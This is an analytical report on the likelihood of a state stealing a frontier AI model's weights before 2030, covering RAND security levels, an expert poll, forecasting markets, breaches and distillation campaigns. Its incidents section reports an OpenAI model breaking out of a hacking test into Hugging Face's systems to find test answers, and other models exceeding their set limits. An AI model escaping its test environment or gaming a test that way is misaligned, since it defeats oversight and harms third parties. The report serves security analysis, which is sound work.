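# Would a state actor steal a frontier AI model before 2030? Expert views and what they imply for security

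## What exactly is the question, and what would count as theft?

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produce these files at great expense, keep them on guarded servers and sell access to the models over the internet. Security specialists have worried for several years that a foreign government will get hold of a copy. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents at an AI security workshop agreed that a state actor would most likely steal a frontier model from a US company before 2030. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) published the result as part of a scenario of how AI might develop through 2027.

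That prediction is almost certain to come true under some definitions of "steal", "state actor" and "frontier model", but very uncertain under others.

### The file, and why a copy is enough

Researchers call the numbers in the file weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines them as parameters that represent the strength of the connections between nodes in a neural network, the web of simple computing units behind current AI models. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the network's output, so they contain everything the model has learned.

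*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is the standard work on protecting weights. It uses "frontier model" to mean one that matches or exceeds the most capable models at the time of its development. The threshold therefore rises as models improve, and a model that met it in 2024 may be unremarkable two years later.

When a thief copies a model's weights, the developer still has its file, customers notice no difference, and the copy performs the same arithmetic as the original. According to RAND, the thief needs only two more things to run the copy, which are computing power and the architecture, meaning the layout of the network that the weights fit into. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the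 structure of the weights. Training a model costs far more. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The cost of running a stolen model does grow with use, and a government would need a great many chips to run one on a national scale. Copying the weights is still theft if the government lacks those chips, although the shortage would limit what it gains.

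Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it. The public uses a system, which combines a model with a chat interface, content filters and other software. Many protections against misuse belong to the system. The developer can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts only because every request passes through its own servers. It cannot do this with a thief, whose requests never reach those servers.

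Other protections are in the weights. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons, and a stolen copy retains that training. But someone who holds the file can easily undo it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that adversaries with a copy could remove the safety measures by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, raises the possibility that a thief could also redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. The developer cannot recall or repair such a copy.

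### Four events that people confuse

People use "stealing AI" to mean different things. In written testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Toner (2026) warned against conflating them, and listed cyber intrusions and insider threats separately from copying a model's abilities through its outputs. This report goes further and distinguishes four events, because only the theft of weights by a state would count as theft for this question.

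Theft of weights means obtaining a usable copy of a closed model's weights without the developer's permission. A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps to itself. Open-weight models don't count, because anyone may download them. Moving data out of an organisation's systems without authorisation is called exfiltration. It counts as theft whatever the method. RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, which include bribery, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins as well as hacking.

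Theft of algorithmic secrets means taking unpublished knowledge about how to train or run a model well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to cover this kind of theft. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained the method before its inventors published it would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief a working capability at once, stolen secrets help only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to use them.

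Weights and secrets also differ enormously in size. Dean puts a frontier model's weights at about two terabytes and a month's most useful secrets at about one kilobyte, which an employee could memorize. Dean gives the ratio as around a million, but these figures make it about two billion. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites two incidents that involved information about AI technology but not the theft of a model: an intruder's access to OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the techniques that went into them, so a state that stole weights could also learn some secrets. A state that stole only secrets would still have to train a model.

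Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends the original model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Some of the original's abilities carry over, but its weights never leave the developer's servers. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six Chinese companies that it accuses of the practice.

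Comparing sources can mislead here because RAND's 2024 study covers the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and counts distillation among the methods of attack. Counting distillation as theft would make the workshop respondents' prediction much easier to satisfy and much less interesting, because one could then argue that what they predicted has been going on since 2024. A distilled model also differs from a stolen one because its maker had to train it, and it may fall well short of the original.

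A leak with no state behind it does not count as theft by a state, even if a state then downloads the weights that everyone else can download. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, perhaps two, that had leaked irretrievably. It refers to a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Every government can download weights once they are on the open internet, so the result may be as bad as a theft, or worse. But a leak of this kind is not evidence that a state can defeat a company's defences.

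### Cases at the edge

If an intelligence service bribes, recruits or pressures an engineer into handing over the weights, a state actor has stolen the model, even if the engineer had a valid password and broke into nothing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define unauthorised acquisition by the transfer, whatever credentials the person held, so an insider who hands material to an outsider has acted without authorisation. This applies to unwilling insiders too, since Dean's category of compromised employees includes people who leak under coercion as well as spies.

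The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many exotic attacks but broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A reader who pictures only hackers will therefore underestimate the odds of theft and look for the wrong defences.

Criminals who sell to a state are harder to classify. A state actor is a government agency, or a group working for or directed by a government. If a ministry commissions a criminal gang to take the weights, the gang is a state actor for that operation. Strictly, it is not one if it steals them on its own initiative and later finds a government buyer, even though the government ends up with the same file. Such a resale is plausible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that thieves who can't use a stolen insight themselves might sell it to someone with more resources, and the same reasoning applies to weights.

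So the chance that some state holds stolen weights by 2030 must be at least as high as the chance that a state steals them. Anyone forecasting the workshop's question should use the narrow reading, but those deciding how well to guard a model should care about the broad one, because defences against ordinary criminals also block one way a government could get a copy.

Private companies raise a similar difficulty. The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI describes the Chinese firms' distillation as happening "likely with Chinese government awareness". If a company stole weights with its government aware of the theft but not directing it, a strict judge would have to say that no state actor had done it. Outsiders would struggle to establish whether the government had directed the theft, and two careful people could score the prediction differently for the same incident.

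Stealing an unreleased model should also count, because a model's capability puts it at the frontier, whether or not it is on sale. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, sometimes for months. Stealing one during that time may even matter most. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a country wanting to move from following closely to leading would have to take internal models as soon as they are trained, since a model stolen after release is already months old. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* judges that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder.

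The same test excludes some real thefts. If a government copied the weights of GPT-4o today, it would have stolen a closed model from a US company. But OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and the frontier has moved far beyond it, so the theft would not settle the question, though it would be evidence of what that government could do next.

### How strong is the thief, and how strong is the lock?

Whether a company is "secure" depends on who is attacking it, so RAND created two matching scales. Operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, classifies attacks by the resources behind them. Security levels, from SL1 to SL5, classify defences by the class of attack they should stop. The amounts in the table are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

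| Attack class | Budget | Team | Duration | Matching protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | $1,000 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional, opportunistic efforts | $10,000 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
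| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | $10 million | 100 people with experience in hacking, espionage and physical operations | A year | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | $1 billion | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

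The classes are points on a continuum, and each can do everything the classes below it can. Budgets rise tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. These budgets exclude resources a state already has. An OC4 team starts with vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, and an OC5 team can also draw on access its government has built up over decades.

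"Likely" is a vague standard, and RAND is more cautious about the top level, SL5, saying only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to hold. Dean tightened the definition for forecasting: a company reaches a given level if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. Most people would call something "likely" at a lower probability than that, so a company could meet RAND's definition but not Dean's.

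SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states. OC4 covers the routine work of the world's leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out such operations more than 100 times a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. Calling a company "safe from state hackers" is therefore ambiguous. A company at SL4 could expect to withstand most routine state attacks, but it might not withstand a leading power that made stealing its weights a national priority. Both levels require measures well beyond normal corporate practice. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

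States can also run operations lower on the scale. RAND defines the classes by resources and uses their names only as illustrations, so an intelligence service that spends a few thousand dollars on deceptive emails is running an OC2 operation. The workshop's prediction is about who steals the weights, while the scale measures how much effort the thief puts in. If a company's defences are weak enough, a state can steal its model with an operation well below OC4.

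## What did the experts say, and how strong is that evidence?

The people who predicted a theft probably knew RAND's scale well, because two of the three statements they voted on concerned SL5. They voted on 16 November 2024 in a session called AI Security Scenario Planning, part of a workshop at FAR.Labs, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, California. Thirty people took part in the session and 27 answered.

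Respondents could agree, disagree or stay neutral on the statement that, before 2030, a US company would "most likely" lose the weights of a frontier model to theft by a state actor. Twenty-one agreed (78 per cent), four were neutral (15 per cent) and two disagreed (7 per cent). Dean published these counts in April 2025, among the raw data behind the security forecast. The answers were anonymous. Dean calls the people at such workshops "security professionals" but doesn't break down their employers or experience, or record their reasons.

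Dean's forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which China steals the best model from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in early 2027. OpenBrain responds by raising its security to SL4, and the US government helps it go further. In a caption to the poll, Dean describes a "strong consensus" and treats it as a sign that security at the time was far too weak to stop a state.

The vote doesn't support quite that much. Nobody voted on China or on 2027, and a respondent who expected some other government to succeed in 2029 would also have agreed. Dean says the forecasts are only "partially informed" by polls, and openly raises two figures from a later poll to suit the scenario's faster pace. The inference about weak security is also somewhat circular. Respondents presumably expected a theft partly because they already believed security was poor, so their vote adds little to whatever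 had convinced them.

### Why 78 per cent is not the chance of theft

The result means that 78 per cent of those who answered agreed with the statement, not that experts see a 78 per cent chance of theft. Someone who put the chance at 55 per cent and someone who put it at 95 per cent would both have agreed and been counted the same way.

The same vote could come from a group that considers theft about as likely as not or from one that considers it very likely. Suppose that agreeing means a probability of 50 per cent or more, staying neutral means exactly 50, and disagreeing means anything lower. If all 21 who agreed were at 50 per cent and the two who disagreed were at zero, the group's average would be 46 per cent. If all 21 were certain of theft and the two who disagreed were just below 50, the average would be 89 per cent.

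Surveys that ask for probabilities can show how widely experts differ. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) asked 111 US national security practitioners and experts how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, a spread that an agree-or-disagree question would have hidden almost entirely.

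Ten people gave numerical estimates at a second FAR.Labs session, held on Zoom in January 2025. For example, they thought there was about a 50% chance that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project chose its staff to avoid this. They also estimated how soon the US government would notice a theft of model weights in 2027, but that question assumed the theft had happened. None of the published questions was about how likely such a theft was.

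The November sample is small as well. If the 27 were a random draw from all qualified experts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who agree would run from about 59 to 89 per cent (using the Wilson method, a standard choice for small samples). A majority of that population would then probably agree, though perhaps not a large one. The three people who didn't answer matter less, because 70 per cent would still have agreed if all three had disagreed. Respondents also didn't simply agree with every statement, since 15 of the 27 disagreed with another one in the poll, about how quickly a determined government could bring AI development up to SL5.

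### No rules for settling the question

Dean published no criteria for deciding whether the prediction has come true, so respondents may have interpreted borderline cases differently. For example, those who would count a government-tolerated hack by a private firm as theft by a state actor will find it easier to agree with the statement.

"Most likely" is also ambiguous. The natural reading is "more likely than not", or above 50 per cent, but some people would only use the phrase for a chance of at least 70 or 80 per cent. A respondent who read it that way and put the chance of theft at 55 per cent might have stayed neutral or disagreed. If so, the poll understates how many people thought theft more likely than not.

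Written criteria can matter even for questions that look simple. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that included a question on when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The organisers ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. To most people it would look like the predicted event, so without a written rule the organisers would have faced a dispute.

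The most careful rules on theft of weights come from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights…* requires the victim to have trained the stolen model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to have revenue above $500 million a year. The thief must take the complete weights, or a saved copy from at least 70 per cent of the way through training. Insiders count if they act for Russian interests. A government must name Russian actors as the thieves, or the victim or a major security firm must do so with support from a major news outlet. Investigative journalism that meets a high standard can also suffice.

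On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated…* accounts for the moving frontier in another way. It sets a threshold for the computing power used to train the stolen model and raises that threshold a hundredfold between 2026 and 2028, so an old model would not qualify.

Rules like these make a question possible to settle, but they also change what is being asked. Under the Manifold rules, a perfectly concealed theft would count as no theft. The workshop's statement covers secret thefts, so it is closer to what a security planner wants to know but much harder to check.

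### The yearly risk behind "most likely"

A respondent could agree with the statement and still think a theft unlikely in any given year. If the risk of theft is the same every year, call it r, then the chance of at least one theft in n years is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The workshop took place about five years before the end of 2029. For that chance to reach 50 per cent over five years, r must be about 13 per cent, which means odds of nearly seven to one against a theft in any given year.

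In December 2026, about three years remain before 2030, and an even chance of theft in that time requires a yearly risk of about 21 per cent. People who assumed a constant risk in 2024 and believe no theft has happened since should have lowered their estimates as the table shows.

| Chance of theft by the end of 2029, judged in November 2024 | Constant yearly risk | Chance left for 2027 to 2029 after two years without a theft |
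|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 34% |
| 65% | 19% | 47% |
| 80% | 28% | 62% |
| 95% | 45% | 83% |

On these assumptions, a respondent who only just agreed in 2024 should disagree today. Only respondents whose 2024 estimate was above about 69 per cent would still agree.

But most of the respondents probably didn't have a constant risk in mind. Models become more worth stealing as they improve, and in Dean's scenario 2025 and 2026 pass without a theft before China succeeds in early 2027. If the risk roughly doubled each year and still added up to 50 per cent over the five years, it would be about 2 per cent in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 30 per cent in 2029. After two years without a theft, the chance of one in the remaining three would be 47 per cent, barely lower than at the start. The lack of a known theft so far is therefore fair evidence against a high, steady risk but very weak evidence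 against a rising one. A theft may also have happened without becoming known, since a competent intelligence service would try to keep it secret.

The statement is also more likely to come true because it covers any US company with a frontier model. If there were four such companies with equal and independent risks, an annual risk of about 3.4 per cent at each would produce a combined risk of 13 per cent a year. Each company would have an 84 per cent chance of keeping its weights safe for five years, but the chance that at least one failed would be 50 per cent. Real attacks wouldn't be independent, since the companies share suppliers and a method that works on one may work on another. Still, a security chief could consistently feel fairly confident about their own company and agree with the workshop's prediction.

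### Who comes to an AI security workshop

The 27 respondents chose to spend a Saturday at an AI security workshop and were not a random sample. People who think that foreign governments pose little threat to AI companies have less reason to attend such an event. Suppose that only half of all qualified people would agree with the statement. The workshop would still show 78 per cent agreement if those people were three and a half times as likely to attend as everyone else. That would be a strong selection effect, but not an absurd one for such a specialised event. If 65 per cent of qualified people would agree, they would only need to be just under twice as likely to attend.

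Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had a similar problem and discuss it at length. They recruited people through professional networks and then through referrals. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys. They warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue. The Berkeley poll had a quarter as many respondents, and Dean gives no comparable account of who responded.

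The respondents' opinions were probably not independent of one another either. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind FAR.Labs, also hosts *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights in which the speaker says that most people have probably read RAND's 2024 report by now. The poll also took RAND's terms for granted. If many of the 21 formed their view from the same report, their votes amount to far fewer than 21 separate judgements. The report may well be right, but any mistake in it would have affected most of the votes.

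The respondents may still be right. People who work on AI security may know of weaknesses that outsiders don't, since companies publish little on the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared subject experts with superforecasters, people who have a proven record of accurate prediction. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, and the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This result gives little reason to put more or less weight on a forecast because it comes from a specialist.

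That result is mildly encouraging for the workshop poll. But the tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, and nothing suggests that anyone in Berkeley stood to gain or lose by their vote.

### What the forecasting sites add

Forecasting sites collect probabilities and score them against outcomes, so they could make up for what the poll lacks, but very few people have forecast anything close to the workshop's question.

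The nearest match by date is the Metaculus question *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier AI lab…*, which covers weights "stolen or leaked" before 1 January 2030. In December 2024 it had six forecasters. Two figures appeared beside it: 65 per cent, labelled "Your forecast of Crowd Median", and 57 per cent, labelled "Your forecast". These appear to be fields for a visitor's own guesses, so it isn't safe to quote either figure as the view of the six forecasters.

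Even a genuine 65 per cent would be weak evidence about theft by states. The Metaculus question covers accidental leaks, thieves of any kind, companies in any country and any model a frontier company has developed, however modest. At least one leading model had already leaked, so 65 per cent might even be low for such a broad question.

More people have traded on Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…*, which had 36 traders and a price of 41 per cent in May 2026. It pays out if, before 2027, Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and says it believes that someone stole the weights of a proprietary model. The question is broader than the workshop's prediction in some ways, because the thief could be a criminal gang and the model need not be at the frontier. It is also narrower in others, because theft by a bribed employee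 wouldn't obviously count as a cyberattack, and the market would resolve to "no" if the company kept quiet about a theft.

The 41 per cent is hard to accept as a literal probability. The market has about seven months left to run, so 41 per cent implies a yearly chance of nearly 60 per cent that a company will *announce* a theft. One trader noted that nobody had documented such a theft in the two and a half years since the market opened. If the yearly chance had been 60 per cent throughout, the chance of going that long without one would have been only about 10 per cent. At the 13 per cent a year that the workshop's statement requires, it would have been about 70 per cent.

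Thin trading may explain the price. A single bet of 78 units of play money moved it from 43.3 to 39.6 per cent, and Manifold gives every newcomer 1,000 units. Two automated traders gave much lower estimates in their comments, 18 per cent and about 25 per cent, mainly because the market counts a theft only if a company admits it. The second also cited the *AI 2027* security forecast, in which the theft happens in 2027, too late for the market. Because that trader used Dean's scenario, which draws partly on the workshop polls, its estimate is not an independent check on the scenario.

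The Manifold market on Russia had careful rules but only three traders. Its price was 50 per cent, probably because hardly anyone had tried to move it.

The forecast with the most participants was *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available…* (2022). From May 2022, 57 people on Metaculus estimated the chance that OPT-175B, a large Meta language model, would get out through a leak or hack by 2023. Their median was 1 per cent, and the model didn't leak, but a different Meta model did the following year. The 1 per cent applied only to OPT-175B over a few months, and small risks like this add up across companies and years.

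Forecasters were similarly cautious on a more recent question about a specific event. In July 2026 AI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* (2026), 14 forecasters gave a 7 per cent chance of confirmation before 2027 that the agents took any OpenAI weights. No state was involved, so the forecast doesn't bear directly on the workshop's prediction.

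| Forecast | Who takes the weights | What else has to be true | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop poll, November 2024 | A state actor | Frontier model, US company, before 2030; may stay secret | 27 | 78% agree |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | Anyone; leaks count too | Any model from a frontier company, before 2030 | 6 | 65%, perhaps not the group's figure |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Anyone, by cyberattack | One of four companies discloses it before 2027 | 36 | 41% |
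| Manifold, on Russia | A sophisticated Russian actor | Public attribution before 2030 | 3 | 50% |
| Metaculus, 2026 | AI agents in one incident | Confirmation before 2027 | 14 | 7% |
| Metaculus, 2022 | Anyone; leaks count too | One Meta model becomes public by 2023 | 57 | 1%; it did not happen |

The results in the last column differ mainly because the questions differ, so an average of them would be meaningless. None of the five site forecasts addresses the general question of whether any state will steal a model from any US company. The two closest in scope have six forecasters and three traders, respectively.

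### Larger groups and named specialists

Bigger gatherings of experts have discussed theft without estimating its probability. In July 2025 about fifty people from government, industry and academia met in Washington for a roundtable, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises. Participants worried that security at AI companies was not keeping up with the growing value of the weights, and several argued that theft would be a strategic and geopolitical problem as well as a corporate one. Some thought that a stolen model could help even a country whose own models were nearly as good. The organisers published no vote on these views, and report opinions with words such as "several" and "numerous".

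The roundtable also had a selection problem. Participants received three papers in advance, one of which was about securing model weights. The organisers had therefore put the subject on the agenda before anyone spoke, and reading the paper probably made participants more likely to discuss it. Its author worked for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI and that co-hosted and funded the event.

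The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues was well suited to asking the workshop's question, but its published results include no estimate of the chance that a state will steal a model. Its 111 respondents answered more than 70 questions between April and July 2026, and 87 per cent of them worked or had worked for the US government, many in defence or intelligence. Theft of weights comes up only in the free-text answers, as one of several harms that poor cybersecurity makes possible. The Future of Life Institute supported both this survey and the Washington roundtable, so the two are less independent than they look.

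The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects probabilities from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The highlights of its May and June 2026 round cover catastrophes, losses from cybercrime and the health of democracies, but not the theft of model weights. An earlier round dealt with security and geopolitics and may have included a question about it. But no large panel appears to have published odds on the workshop's prediction, which leaves the 27 votes in Berkeley as the most direct evidence of expert opinion.

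Named specialists tend to describe only the state of companies' defences. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the non-profit Palisade Research, gave a talk called *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He thinks the problem can be solved without new fundamental science, which makes it easier than some other problems in AI safety. The speaker in FAR.AI's *Security* estimates that most frontier companies are somewhere between SL2 and SL3, well short of what a company would need if a state made it a priority target. Neither assessment gives a probability of theft or directly implies one. Weak security makes theft easier, but a government still has to want the weights enough to try, and then succeed.

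There is some dissent, although it's hard to measure. A 2025 episode of the AI Policy Podcast, *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, includes a segment on the debate over "AI security doomerism". Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and Rohlf is a security engineer at Meta. The segment suggests that some people in the field find the alarm excessive. Such people may be scarce at AI security workshops, so two votes out of 27 may not reflect how common their view is elsewhere.

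### Is there a consensus?

Dean's "strong consensus" fairly describes this group, since 21 of the 23 people who took a side agreed. The phrase would be an overstatement if applied to experts in general, because nobody seems to have asked a large group of intelligence officers, corporate security chiefs or experienced forecasters.

The vote is also two years old. Companies have worked on security since then, and in July and August 2026, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount, AI models went beyond the limits set for them and acted against real systems. The same 27 people might answer differently today, but it isn't obvious in which direction.

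Most of the poll's respondents, who were close to the problem and answered anonymously, thought theft more likely than not. That is a reason to hesitate before putting the chance at 5 or 10 per cent, even after allowing generously for who took part. The poll barely helps in choosing between 50 and 90 per cent.

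## Has a state already done it, and would the public know?

No company or government has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights by anyone. Attackers broke into several AI companies in 2026, but no confirmed theft of frontier weights appears to have come to light by early December 2026.

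That doesn't rule out a secret theft, but the known incidents give some idea of how people get inside AI companies and how long the news takes to come out.

### The nearest known cases

| Case | Who did it | What they got | State involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | A software engineer at the company | Trade secrets about AI data centres | Meant to benefit China; no proof that China directed it |
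| OpenAI, 2023 | An unidentified hacker | Details of internal discussions | None known |
| Microsoft, 2023–2024 | Hackers linked to Russian intelligence | Email and some source code | Yes |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | A small online group that included a contractor | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | None known |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's own AI agents | Access to some systems, in search of test answers | No |
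| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Criminals | Billing records, credentials and datasets | None known |

Only the hack of Microsoft's email, which Bengio and colleagues also mention, was clearly a state operation. In January 2024 Microsoft announced that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading the email of some senior leaders and of security and legal staff. The US and British governments say the group belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers gained access in late November 2023, and Microsoft noticed about seven weeks later. Microsoft first said it had no evidence that they had accessed source code or AI systems, but in March it reported that they had since accessed some of its source code.

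A state's hackers spent weeks inside Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main cloud provider at the time. Access to email accounts is still far short of access to the servers that hold a model's weights.

The Google case involved an insider, the engineer Linwei Ding. The US Justice Department indicted Ding in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Ding took files describing the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not a model. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. For economic espionage, a jury must find that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not that the government asked for it. According to prosecutors, Ding began copying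 files in May 2022, and Google became suspicious only in December 2023.

An intrusion at OpenAI in 2023 shows that an AI company can keep a security breach from the public for more than a year. The hacker got into an internal messaging system and took details of employees' conversations about the company's technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It didn't tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it. OpenAI may well have been right about the hacker, but until then nobody outside the company could question its judgement.

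In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was so good at hacking (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access that same day. They had used it regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed where to find the model by using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

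These people could use the model but didn't have a copy of it. Anthropic gave more detail in an August risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This is probably the incident Bloomberg described, since about two weeks passed between the model's announcement and the news story. Anthropic says nobody took weights or breached its core networks. It also says it learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

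David Lindner, a corporate security chief, speculated to Fortune that China already had access to Mythos. No public evidence supports this, but it isn't far-fetched. If a small online group could use the model for two weeks before Anthropic found out, a foreign intelligence service might have done the same. Such access would have been a serious lapse, but not a theft of the model's weights.

An OpenAI model caused the Hugging Face incident, which at first looked like an attack by an unknown outsider. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had breached some of its systems and said it didn't know which model the attacker had used. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been giving an unreleased model a hacking test with its safeguards switched off. The model broke out of the test environment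 and into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI admitted this on 21 July, and *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported the next day that the company was still investigating. No state took part, and forecasters on Metaculus thought it unlikely that anyone would confirm a theft of OpenAI's weights by the agents.

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators traced the first to a well-known criminal group that was after money. In the second, intruders came in through a cloud provider, reached Fireworks' development machines and took datasets and other AI-related data. Greig mentions no stolen frontier weights. Notion, one of the affected customers, had been using Fireworks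 to run open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

Google's security researchers have seen criminals hijack companies' paid access to AI models and resell it, sometimes costing the victim more than $100,000 in a day. A government could buy this access, but it would get only answers from the models, not their weights.

### The distillation campaigns

The US government's most prominent accusations of AI theft in 2026 concerned distillation. Anthropic made the largest specific claim in a letter to two US senators, dated 10 June. It said that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude models between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

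That comes to about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy ordinary user could easily match. In February Anthropic had attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, so the campaign it blamed on Alibaba was larger than those three combined. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

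Anthropic could count the exchanges because they all passed through its servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that details attached to one set of requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was running and checked its timing against the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours.

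In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, partly through grey-market resellers who disguise where requests come from. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and list the models they say each company used. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

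Some of these details can't be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The models that Moonshot allegedly exploited include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These slips don't undermine the main accusation, which is consistent with what Anthropic reported from its own records. But they are a reason not to trust every detail of an official attribution, even one from three agencies.

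The agencies are also cautious about the Chinese government's role, saying only that it was likely aware. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) rightly points out that being aware of the activity does not mean directing it, and that the agencies are not certain even of the awareness.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying they had no factual or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It called distillation a neutral and common technique, said US companies distil Chinese models too, and accused the US of double standards. It offered talks but promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

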